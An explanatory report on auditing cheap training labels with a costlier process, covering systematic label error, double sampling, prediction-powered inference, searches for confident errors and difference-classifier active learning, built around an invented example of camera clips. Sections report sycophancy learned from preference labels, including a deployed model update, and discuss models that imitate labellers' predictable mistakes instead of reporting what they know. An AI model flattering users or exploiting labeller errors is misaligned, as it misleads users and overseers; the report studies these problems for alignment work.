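# Auditing a cheap labelling process with a more expensive one: how to find and learn from systematic errors in training labels

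## Cheap labels, expensive labels and systematic errors

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that carry labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. Training usually requires too many labels to produce them all by the best method. A hospital may be able to pay residents, but not senior physicians, to read a hundred thousand scans. Developers of language models rely on quick judgements from crowd workers, on users who click a thumbs-up button and, increasingly, on other language models. All of these sources make mistakes, and many of the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn. One response is auditing, in which developers re-check some of the labels by a slower and more reliable method and use what they find to correct the training data.

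The *cheap process* labels most or all of the data. The *expensive process* is more reliable but costs more, so developers apply it to only some of the data. Neither is guaranteed to produce the *target*, the answer the developers want for each input. An *audit* applies the expensive process to a chosen subset of inputs that already have cheap labels. If the two processes disagree on an input and the developers train on the expensive label, that example is a *correction*. If both processes give the same wrong answer, they make a *shared error*, which an audit can't reveal because it only shows where the processes disagree.

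### The 100,000 clips

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A camera films an object in a room, and the developers have 100,000 recorded clips. They want to label each clip according to whether the object is still in the room. In the cheap process, one person watches the clip once and answers. In the expensive process, a panel also checks other cameras and the building's logs, which costs 50 times as much per clip. Labelling all 100,000 clips with the cheap process would cost the same as having the panel label 2,000.

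The single viewer answers "yes" for 95,000 clips and "no" for the other 5,000. All the "no" answers are right, but 2,000 of the "yes" answers are wrong. In each of those 2,000 clips, a screen blocks the camera while somebody removes the object behind it. The viewer doesn't see anybody carry anything away and assumes that nothing has changed. To keep the arithmetic simple, the screen appears in no other clip. The cheap labels are 98% accurate overall, which many projects would consider good.

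### Random and systematic error

If the viewer's 2,000 mistakes had instead come from lapses of attention, scattered over the collection regardless of what the clips show, they would be random errors, and nothing in a clip would indicate that its label is wrong. A *systematic error* is a mistake that one can predict from the input, as one can predict the viewer's mistakes from the screen. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes much the same distinction, describing systematic errors as departing from the intended concept "in a consistent and predictable way".

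Random errors mostly average out as data accumulate. Suppose a question has K possible answers and the labelling process errs with probability ρ, choosing evenly among the wrong answers. The correct answer then appears with probability 1 − ρ and each wrong answer with probability ρ/(K − 1), so the correct answer is the most likely label as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 90% for a question with ten answers. A learner that has seen enough similar inputs can therefore recover the correct answer by giving the most frequent label. With a 15% error rate on a yes-or-no question, the majority of eleven independent labels is wrong less than 0.3% of the time.

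Neural networks come close to this ideal. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain networks approach the best accuracy any classifier could have, given unlimited data and an error rate below the same threshold. Earlier, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and still obtained test accuracy above 90%. Among 100 random labels each digit appears about ten times, so the clean label gives the correct digit a lead of roughly eleven to ten. A network can learn from that narrow lead if the dataset is large enough, so random errors increase the amount of data needed.

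No amount of extra data would correct the errors on screen clips. In a collection ten times as large, the viewer would mislabel 20,000 of these clips, all as "yes". Because the most common label for these clips is wrong, a learner that fits the labels well learns "screen up, object present" as if it were part of the task.

Research on noisy labels long concentrated on the easier problem of errors that depend at most on the true class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, noted that most existing methods assumed errors of this kind. Under that assumption, annotators might mistake dogs for cats more often than for fish, but every dog is equally likely to be mislabelled. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) compared such errors with errors that depend on the features of the input. Classifiers were robust to class-dependent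 errors up to a threshold, while even small amounts of feature-dependent error could lower accuracy significantly. Networks also tend to fit random mistakes late in training, after the easier patterns, which gives developers a chance to spot them. In the experiments of *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021), however, the network fitted feature-dependent mistakes alongside the clean labels from the beginning, so developers could not spot them this way.

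Accuracy is a poor guide to how much harm a set of labels will do. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates annotators whose labels are used to estimate a treatment's effect. One annotator is 93.6% accurate but tends to miss positive cases in the treatment group. Another is 93.8% accurate but misses 3% of positive cases in the treatment group and 30% of those in the untreated group. Although the two are almost equally accurate, their errors bias the estimate in opposite directions.

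Using language models as the cheap process does not remove systematic errors, and polling several models may not either. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agreed more with one another than with human annotators, which suggests that they share systematic errors. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that small classifiers trained on labels from language models perform worse and stop improving early. One would expect this plateau if new labels repeated old mistakes, but the classifiers also gave unstable predictions, so systematic error may not be the whole explanation.

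### Three things a learner might become

Suppose the screen clips still contain enough evidence, perhaps a reflection in a window, for a capable model to infer that the object has gone. Training on the clips could then produce at least three learners. The *intended model* reports what it represents as true, so it matches the target wherever that representation is correct. The *cheap imitator* predicts what the single viewer would say, and the *expensive imitator* predicts what the panel would say. Both imitators may also represent the object's location correctly, but they use that information only to predict someone else's answer.

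| Clips | Number | Target | Intended model | Cheap imitator | Expensive imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen, object present | 93,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No screen, object gone | 5,000 | no | no | no | no |
| Screen up, object gone | 2,000 | no | no | yes | no |
| Screen up, object gone, other cameras and logs falsified | none yet | no | no | yes | yes |

The intended model and the model that imitates the cheap labels give identical answers on the 98,000 correctly labelled clips. They differ only on the 2,000 clips where the screen is up and the cheap labels are wrong. The imitator matches all 100,000 labels, while the intended model appears to make 2,000 mistakes, so the labels favour the imitator. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who calls the imitator the "instrumental" model, points out in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that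 if the training data contain predictable errors, a model that anticipates them gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly.

Throwing out the 2,000 bad labels would only make the two models fit the remaining labels equally well. Scott Alexander explains why in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), using a closely related puzzle in which a thief tapes a photograph of a diamond over the lens of the security camera. Clips in which the diamond is safe, and people correctly say so, fit "the diamond is safe" and "people think the diamond is safe" equally well, however many clips there are. Something other than the labels has to decide between them, such as how many bits it takes to specify each model. To tell the two apart by their answers, developers need correctly labelled clips that people would get wrong.

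### Where the problem comes from

The statistical line of work is older than the alignment line. Survey statisticians check a cheap measurement taken on everyone against a better measurement taken on a few. Researchers in active learning, who study algorithms that choose which labels to buy, adopted a similar approach. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) pairs a cheap "weak labeler", such as a medical resident, with a costly oracle, such as a physician. Some earlier models assumed that the weak labeller's errors were spread uniformly, but Zhang and Chaudhuri's allows them to occur anywhere. Their algorithm trains a *difference classifier* to predict the inputs on which the two labellers will disagree, and buys the oracle's labels for those inputs. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) drops the assumption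 that a good difference classifier exists. The alignment line comes from Christiano's 2021 proposal to use a "complex" labelling process to catch the errors of a "simple" one. The two lines define success differently. Zhang and Chaudhuri measure error against the oracle's labels, so a model that perfectly imitated the physician would succeed. Christiano would count that model as a failure, because he wants a model to report the information it has even where the best available labeller would get the answer wrong.

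### Flattery, a systematic error in real labels

Developers train assistants partly on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two replies. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns to predict those choices and then scores new replies during further training. If people tend to pick replies that agree with the user, the error is systematic, because the prompt often contains the user's opinion and a model can learn to favour replies that match it. The trained assistant may then show sycophancy, a tendency to endorse what users believe whether or not it is true.

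Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of replies by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more concise, and estimated how strongly each feature predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and more truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

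They then collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive flattering replies with truthful ones. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher in 45% of cases. Crowd workers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained correction, but were less reliable on harder misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each flattering reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts.

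How a bias of this kind gets from the labels into an assistant is the subject of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described). Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with it before this training. Under light training of strength β, that probability changes by approximately

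β · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the average reward for replies that agree and r₀ the average for replies that correct the user. Agreement grows when the reward model scores it higher on average, and hardly moves when p is already close to zero or one. Public reward models scored agreement higher on roughly 30 to 40% of such prompts. When Shapira and his co-authors repeatedly picked the top-scoring reply from a batch, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

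The same fault has affected a deployed product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, and that the model became noticeably more sycophantic. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes, including the use of these clicks.

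Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) narrow the original finding in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade replies in three preference datasets and, unlike most earlier studies, separated warranted agreement from unwarranted. Labellers preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one in all three datasets. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias is therefore present in some labels and absent from others, depending on who does the labelling and what they are asked to do.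 As with the screen clips, an average over the whole dataset can hide a much larger error in one part of it.

Users' ratings are still a doubtful substitute for the truth. In two studies with about 200 participants each, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an assistant instructed to put accuracy first with the same model under no special instructions. When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first assistant was right 81.9% of the time and the uninstructed one 59.6%, yet participants rated the more accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every released model it tested was sycophantic, with no significant trend since 2024.

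Biased labels do not explain all sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models at successive stages of training. Giving up a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training, when preference labels are introduced, and present in every model afterwards. But deference to a claim placed in the prompt was present in every base model, before any preference labels were used.

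## Random audits, and searches for errors too rare to sample

Developers rarely know in advance whether their cheap labels contain a pattern like the screen clips, or how much of the data it affects. The simplest way to find out is a random audit, in which they draw inputs at random, have the expensive process label them without access to the cheap labels, and count the disagreements separately for each cheap label. Random selection makes the sample representative of the whole collection, whatever the errors have in common.

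### Counting disagreements

Suppose the developers audit 1,000 of the 100,000 clips, which costs half as much as all the cheap labels did. A typical draw looks like this:

| Viewer's answer | Clips in the collection | Clips audited | Panel answers "yes" | Panel answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 95,000 | 950 | 930 | 20 |
| no | 5,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The panel overturns 20 of the 1,000 labels, so the estimated error rate is 2%. All 20 errors are among the "yes" clips, where the rate is about 2.1%. Extending these rates to the whole collection gives the true share of "no":

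0.95 × (20/950) + 0.05 × (50/50) = 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

Based on the cheap labels alone, that share would be 5%. The general rule is to multiply each cheap label's share of the collection by the fraction of audited inputs with that label to which the expensive process gives the answer in question, then add the results.

Survey statisticians call this design double sampling, or two-phase sampling. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces it to work by Neyman in 1938. Tenenbein adapted it in 1970 to categories that a fallible device may assign wrongly, according to *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), which studies an annual survey of American farms. Until that study, the agency that runs the survey had assumed that none of its surveys contained misclassifications.

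### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers took up nearly the same method once models began to supply the cheap labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average a model's predictions over a large dataset and then correct that average by the mean error they observe in a small, reliably labelled one. Let f be the cheap label, Y the expensive label, N the size of the collection and n the number of audited inputs. The estimate is

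(mean of f over all N inputs) + (mean of Y − f over the n audited inputs).

If "no" counts as 1 and "yes" as 0, the clips give 0.05 + 20/1,000 = 0.07, as before. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √(σₑ²/n + σ_f²/N),

where σₑ² is the variance of the errors Y − f and σ_f² is the variance of the cheap labels. For the clips σₑ² is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and σ_f² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The margin comes to 0.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 6.1% to 7.9% and excludes the 5% that the cheap labels suggest.

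The panel's 1,000 answers would also give an unbiased estimate on their own, but the interval would run from 5.4% to 8.6%. The panel would have to label about 3,200 clips to match the precision of the combined estimate, which is more precise because the viewer's errors vary less from clip to clip than the panel's answers do. But 2,200 extra panel labels would cost only slightly more than 100,000 cheap ones, so the cheap labels would hardly be worth buying for this estimate alone. They are worth buying because the developers need them for training anyway.

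Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976, a connection Angelopoulos and colleagues also mention. She also warns that if developers compute one correction from the whole audit and apply it to two groups separately, the estimated difference between the groups is biased whenever their average errors differ. Collecting more of the expensive labels does not reduce this bias. The clips are an extreme case. A single correction adds two percentage points to the share of "no" in every group, which raises the estimate from 0% to 2% among screen clips, where the true share is 100%, and from a correct 5.1% to 7.1% among the others. Each group needs its own correction, but a draw of 1,000 clips contains only about 20 screen clips, which leaves little data for computing theirs.

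The combined estimate can also be less precise than one based on the expensive labels alone. The variances given in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) imply that cheap labels help a small audit only if their covariance with the expensive labels is more than half their own variance. An extension called PPI++ deals with this by multiplying the cheap labels' contribution by a factor λ. Developers choose λ to minimise the variance, so it shrinks towards zero when the cheap labels are uninformative.

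Song and colleagues stress two other conditions. Developers must not estimate a model's errors on the examples they used to train it, because the errors will look too small. In their housing-price data, reusing examples this way produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often. Developers must also choose the inputs to audit at random. If the chance of an audit depends on the unknown answer, every method they tested gives biased results, including the one that ignores the cheap labels.

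A random audit need not sample every item with equal probability, however. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a design in which a language model rates every item and people rate a subsample. Its estimator remains valid if either the model that predicts the human ratings or the assumed sampling probabilities are correct. Developers who run an audit set the probabilities themselves, so they can audit "no" clips at ten times the rate of "yes" clips and adjust for the difference without having to trust the viewer.

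### How much weak labels help

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which works backwards from the cheap process's error rates. In the audit the panel says "no" to 70 clips and the viewer says "no" to only 50 of those, a detection rate of 71%. The viewer raises no false alarms, so dividing the 5% share of "no" labels by the detection rate again gives 7%. With false alarms the formula is

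θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where θ is the true share of "no", p is the share of cheap "no" labels, q₁ is the detection rate and q₀ is the rate at which the cheap process correctly says "yes". The denominator approaches zero as the cheap process approaches guesswork, and small errors in the estimated rates then cause large errors in the result. Chen and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise in large samples than prediction-powered inference for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any estimator can be, and so is the maximum-likelihood method.

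They then tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using between 414 and 494 votes for each of three pairs of assistants. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as cheap judges, and a random 10% of the human votes served as the audit. In some cases, intervals based on the judges alone missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as intended, and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, against 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But by the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each audit would alone give an interval roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so judges this weak appear to have added no precision. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) argues that modestly accurate predictions can still help when they are cheap and cover a very large population, though they must have some real correlation with the answers.

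Repeated cheap judgements are a poor substitute for the expensive process when estimating the error rate, because they can repeat the same error. If the viewer changed his mind about some clips, the inconsistency would reveal something about his reliability, but he would say "yes" to the screen clips every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated repeated judgements with correlated errors and found that additional ratings did not remove the bias in a standard model's estimate of the error rate. A model that allows for the correlation did better, but at a correlation of 0.5 its 95% intervals for the true share contained the right value only 75% of the time.

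### The chance of missing a pattern

An audit can also serve to discover a pattern that nobody suspected. If the pattern affects a fraction p of the inputs, each random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and m independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^m.

For the screen clips p is 2%, so 150 draws miss them about 5% of the time, and an audit of 1,000 is almost certain to include some. If a pattern affects 0.1% of the clips, an audit of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 draws, which would cost one and a half times as much as the cheap labels for the entire collection. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of drawing at least one example takes 3/p draws. The panel confirmed all 50 of the "no" labels it checked, but by the same rule, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

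These figures are for seeing the pattern once, but a single disagreement is easily mistaken for a lapse of attention. The chance of seeing at least two screen clips in 150 draws is only about 80%, and recognising what the errors have in common may take more than two examples.

Rare categories make the problem much worse. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid pages containing it. Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that the classifier correctly labels 95% of pages of each kind. A reviewer who checked pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one page of hate speech that the classifier had passed as harmless, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged.

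A common remedy is to check the cases on which the classifier is least confident. That finds more errors per page, but mostly near the decision boundary, where the developers already expected trouble. This check would miss the screen clips, because the viewer labels them confidently. Attenberg and colleagues call confident mistakes "unknown unknowns", and they designed a system in which people search for them.

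### Paying people to beat the machine

In their system, the classifier is the cheap process and trusted human judges are the expensive one. Workers recruited online submitted web addresses they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five submissions and up to 50 cents for each one where the judges overruled the classifier.

In the early versions, workers waited minutes or hours for the judges and could not tell whether they were playing well, so the designers began to show them the classifier's verdict at once. Most submissions were then harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some workers submitted random pages and claimed that the classifier was wrong about them. To fix this, the designers made each type of error a separate task, which let them reject irrelevant submissions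 immediately. They also made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its mistake.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the final version with standard quality control, in which reviewers check equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence. For hate speech, the classifier had mislabelled 27% of the pages that workers submitted, against 9% of those in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' advantage, because they could see a page and the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit it, and the percentages leave out the pages they discarded. The difference in severity is more persuasive. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless, whereas in most errors from the standard check it was only narrowly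 wrong.

To find out whether the errors the workers had found were isolated or followed patterns, the researchers trained a new model on some of them and tested it on others. It did well, so the errors shared features that a model could learn. It did poorly on errors from the standard check, and a model trained on those did poorly on the errors the workers had found. The two methods evidently found different errors, so a developer who can afford both has reason to use both.

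Later papers gave the search more direction. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) proposed an algorithm to guide it, though the algorithm still needs an oracle to identify which confident predictions are wrong. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* uses algorithms to approximate a classifier's confident predictions with readable rules, then challenges workers to find cases where a rule fails. A similar rule for the viewer might be "if nobody carries the object away in view of the camera, answer yes". Somebody paid to find a case where that rule fails will probably think of using a screen to hide the object's removal.

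### Language models as searchers

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, had either people or a language model do the search. The search started from texts that a small classifier had labelled wrongly with at least 65% confidence. The person or model first described what might have caused each mistake, such as an unusual synonym, then proposed a different weakness that nobody had yet observed, and wrote new labelled examples to fit both descriptions. The researchers added these examples, equal to about 2% of the original training set, and retrained the classifier.

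On three text-classification tasks, confident errors fell by 22.4% with examples from the language model and by 15.8% with examples from people, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The model's examples cost less than a tenth as much as people's. People did better on some tasks familiar to them. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so a current model would probably do better.

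The results measure the benefit of retraining, which is only indirect evidence that the searchers described the blind spots correctly. In a preliminary test, the researchers planted blind spots by hand and then reduced them. In the main experiments, however, the searcher both invented each example and labelled it, so no expensive process checked the label. If the searcher relies on the same mistaken assumption as the cheap process, the new data will contain the same errors.

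### Cases with a known answer

Developers can construct cases whose answers they already know, so that they don't have to rely on anyone's judgement. For example, they might put up a screen, have an actor remove the object behind it, and show the recording to the viewer. If he says the object is still there, they know he is wrong without asking the panel. For a question in words, they can write a hypothetical case and stipulate the facts, including facts that the person answering cannot see.

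Small changes to real examples work on the same principle. Lippmann and colleagues used software that replaced words or altered characters without changing the meaning, so the original label still applied. In one illustration, replacing "sad" with "dejected" led a classifier to rate an unhappy message as positive with 94% confidence. The researchers read 100 of the altered texts and found none in which the correct label had changed.

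Constructed cases can also expose errors that the viewer and the panel share, which a random audit cannot. The developers could falsify the other cameras and the building's logs as well as putting up the screen. The viewer and the panel would then both answer "yes", and the developers would know that both were wrong. No clip of this kind exists in the collection, so p is zero and random sampling would never find one. But the method works only for questions whose answers the developers can control, and only for deceptions that somebody has thought of.

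### What search costs

A search can help developers find kinds of error, but they need a random sample to estimate how common each kind is. Searchers are trying to find failures, so if the viewer mislabels a quarter of the clips they submit, the pattern behind those errors might affect 2% of the collection or one clip in a million. For the same reason, developers must keep these errors out of the random audit. Adding 50 submitted errors to an audit that found 20 in 1,000 would raise the apparent error rate from 2% to 6.7%, and the estimated share of "no" from 7% to 11.7%.

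Invented cases may also differ from real ones in unintended ways. Staged clips might all show the same actor or lighting, and a model trained on them could learn to treat staged clips as a separate category while repeating the viewer's mistakes elsewhere. Lippmann and colleagues discarded invented texts that were too different from the training data. Such a filter removes unrealistic examples, but may also remove the unfamiliar situations that the search was meant to find.

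## Predicting where the cheap labels are wrong

The random audit of 1,000 clips found 20 errors, all in clips with a screen. If the panel kept drawing clips at random, it would find about one error for every 50 clips it checked. The developers can speed this up by training a difference classifier on the audited clips, each marked by whether the panel agreed with the viewer. The panel then checks the clips that the classifier flags as likely disagreements.

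Suppose the classifier flags 3,000 of the 100,000 clips, including 1,900 of the 2,000 that the viewer got wrong. Having the panel check the flagged clips costs as much as 150,000 cheap labels. With 50,000 for the initial audit and 100,000 for the viewer's own labels, the total is 300,000, compared with 5,000,000 for having the panel label every clip. For 6% of that price, the developers reduce the share of wrong labels from 2% to 0.1%. If the panel had checked 3,000 random clips instead, it would have caught about 60 errors.

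### Why missed errors matter more than false alarms

The 100 remaining errors probably have something in common. Perhaps the room is dark in those clips and the classifier can't detect the screen. All the dark clips that show a screen then keep the label "yes", and a learner trained on the corrected labels may predict "no" for a screen in good light and "yes" for one in the dark. Zhang and Chaudhuri call this approach statistically inconsistent, meaning that the learner may never approach the best achievable accuracy, however much data it gets. The problem arises when no available difference classifier can predict the disagreements perfectly.

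Ordinary training makes it worse by treating a missed disagreement and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose the developers can choose among four difference classifiers:

| Clips flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Total mistakes | Cost of checking, as a share of relabelling everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 1,400 | 600 | 100 | 700 | 1.5% |
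| 3,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 3% |
| 12,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12% |

Ordinary training would pick the classifier that flags 1,500 clips, which makes the fewest mistakes in total but would leave 600 wrong labels in the data. A missed error does more harm than a false alarm, because the learner trains on the wrong label, whereas a false alarm only wastes one panel label. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore set a strict limit on missed disagreements and choose the classifier that flags the fewest inputs while staying within it. With a limit of 100, that is the classifier that flags 3,000 clips. The limit is proportional to the error the developers will accept in the final learner, so the bias from missed disagreements shrinks as they aim for higher accuracy.

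### Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm

The algorithm starts with unlabelled inputs and can request labels from either labeller for any of them. It has to choose a classifier from a fixed set, such as all those that separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line. The chosen classifier's error rate, measured against the oracle's labels, should be at most ε higher than that of the best classifier in the set, and the algorithm should use as few oracle labels as possible.

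At every stage, some classifiers fit the data well enough that they could still be the best. If all these candidates give the same answer for an input, the algorithm uses that answer and asks neither labeller. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which the candidates disagree with each other, whether or not the two labellers do. To test whether an input is in this region, the algorithm trains one classifier without constraints and another that must give the opposite answer on that input. If the second fits the data almost as well as the first, the input is in the region.

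The algorithm works in rounds, and each round halves the permitted excess error. Reaching 1% takes seven rounds. In each one, the algorithm

1. draws random inputs from the disagreement region and has both labellers label them;
2. trains a new difference classifier on these inputs, subject to the limit on missed disagreements;
3. draws a fresh set of inputs, infers the labels of those outside the region, and asks the oracle about those inside it that the difference classifier flags and the weak labeller about the rest;
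4. drops the candidates that fit the new labels poorly, which usually shrinks the region.

Training the difference classifier only inside the region saves expensive labels. Let φ be the probability that a random input falls in the region, and let d′ be the VC dimension of the set of difference classifiers. VC dimension measures flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can divide into "agree" and "disagree" in every possible way. If the difference classifier had to work everywhere, it could miss disagreements on only a fraction of about ε of all inputs, and learning to that standard takes on the order of d′/ε expensive labels. But the algorithm never uses the weak labeller's answers outside the region, so misses there do no harm. The same number of misses, all inside the region, is a fraction ε/φ of the inputs there. Replacing ε with ε/φ gives

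d′ / (ε/φ) = d′φ/ε.

For example, suppose the developers want to confirm that a particular difference classifier misses errors in no more than 0.1% of all clips. By the 3/p rule, they need about 3,000 randomly drawn clips without a miss. If only 10% of clips are in the region, the classifier can miss errors in up to 1% of those and still meet the target, so 300 clips from the region are enough. The factor d′ is needed because the algorithm chooses among many classifiers, some of which will look good by luck.

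These expressions show how the amount of labelling needed grows, but they leave out logarithms and some very large constants. For d′ = 10, φ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the algorithm's formula gives a sample of about 106 million inputs for training one difference classifier. Anyone who applies the idea will have to find a workable sample size by experiment.

### When the method saves nothing

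A classifier can always satisfy the limit on missed disagreements by flagging every input, and sometimes it has to send nearly all of them to the panel. This would happen if the viewer's errors were random lapses of attention, or if the weak labeller were wrong almost everywhere in the region. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove only that, in the worst case, the number of oracle labels their algorithm needs is of the same order as for active learning without a weak labeller.

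The method can also stop saving labels after the early rounds. Weak labellers often make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, and as the candidates become more alike, the disagreement region consists mostly of these cases. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest that developers who suspect this should switch to ordinary active learning once the permitted error is small enough.

Training the difference classifier also takes labels. If the best classifier in the set disagrees with the oracle at a rate ν > 0, the number of labels needed to find it grows with ν²/ε², while the number needed to train the difference classifier grows only with ν/ε. At high accuracy, where ε is small, the difference classifier therefore adds relatively few labels to the total. But if ν is zero, ordinary active learning needs so few labels that a difference classifier as flexible as the main one can take as many labels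 to train as it saves.

The gain can be large in favourable cases. Zhang and Chaudhuri give an example with linear decision boundaries and evenly spread inputs in d dimensions. If a difference classifier can catch every disagreement while flagging at most a fraction ν of inputs, the main term in the number of expensive labels needed falls by a factor of about √d, or tenfold for inputs with 100 features.

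### Doing without a difference classifier

Zhang and Chaudhuri's savings depend on a difference classifier that misses few disagreements and raises few false alarms. Chen's 2022 algorithm does not need one. Inside the disagreement region it asks for the expensive label with some probability P, and otherwise uses the cheap label alone. It then scores each candidate h on each input by

[h ≠ c] + w · ([h ≠ e] − [h ≠ c]),

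where c is the cheap label, e is the expensive label, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The weight w is 1/P if the algorithm bought the expensive label and 0 if it did not. The first term is the candidate's error according to the cheap label, and the second corrects it. Since the correction applies with probability P and has weight 1/P, the score is right on average, however bad the cheap labels are. Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea to correct an average.

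If P is 3%, for example, each correction is multiplied by about 33. Every input in the region has some chance of being checked, so no kind of error there can stay hidden indefinitely. The correction is zero wherever the two labels agree, so if the cheap labels are accurate, P can be small without making the scores noisy.

The algorithm works in blocks and begins each one by estimating how accurate the weak labeller's cheap labels are inside the current region. If they are too inaccurate, it ignores them. Even if the weak labeller is malicious, the number of expensive labels needed is at most of the same order as it would be without a weak labeller.

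Chen replaces the old assumption with a milder one, that the weak labeller's error rate varies little within the region. The clips violate it about as badly as possible, because the viewer is always wrong about screen clips and always right about the others. If the region contains both kinds, Chen's theorem does not guarantee any saving, but a difference classifier could learn the pattern from a modest audit. Chen also concludes that the older method can do better when a simple difference classifier fits the errors.

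The proofs do not cover the version of the algorithm used in the experiments, which was simplified for neural networks. The task was to recognise handwritten digits in corrupted images. When the weak labels contained only random errors, the algorithm saved up to 80% of the expensive labels. In a more realistic test, the weak labels came from networks trained on images with other kinds of corruption, so their errors were more likely to follow a pattern. The algorithm then needed about 40% as many expensive labels as a learner that requested them at random, and 56% as many as an active learner without weak labels.

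### Signals that need no audit

Training a difference classifier requires some labels from the expensive process. Developers can start without them by training a model on the cheap labels and checking its predictions for signs of labelling errors.

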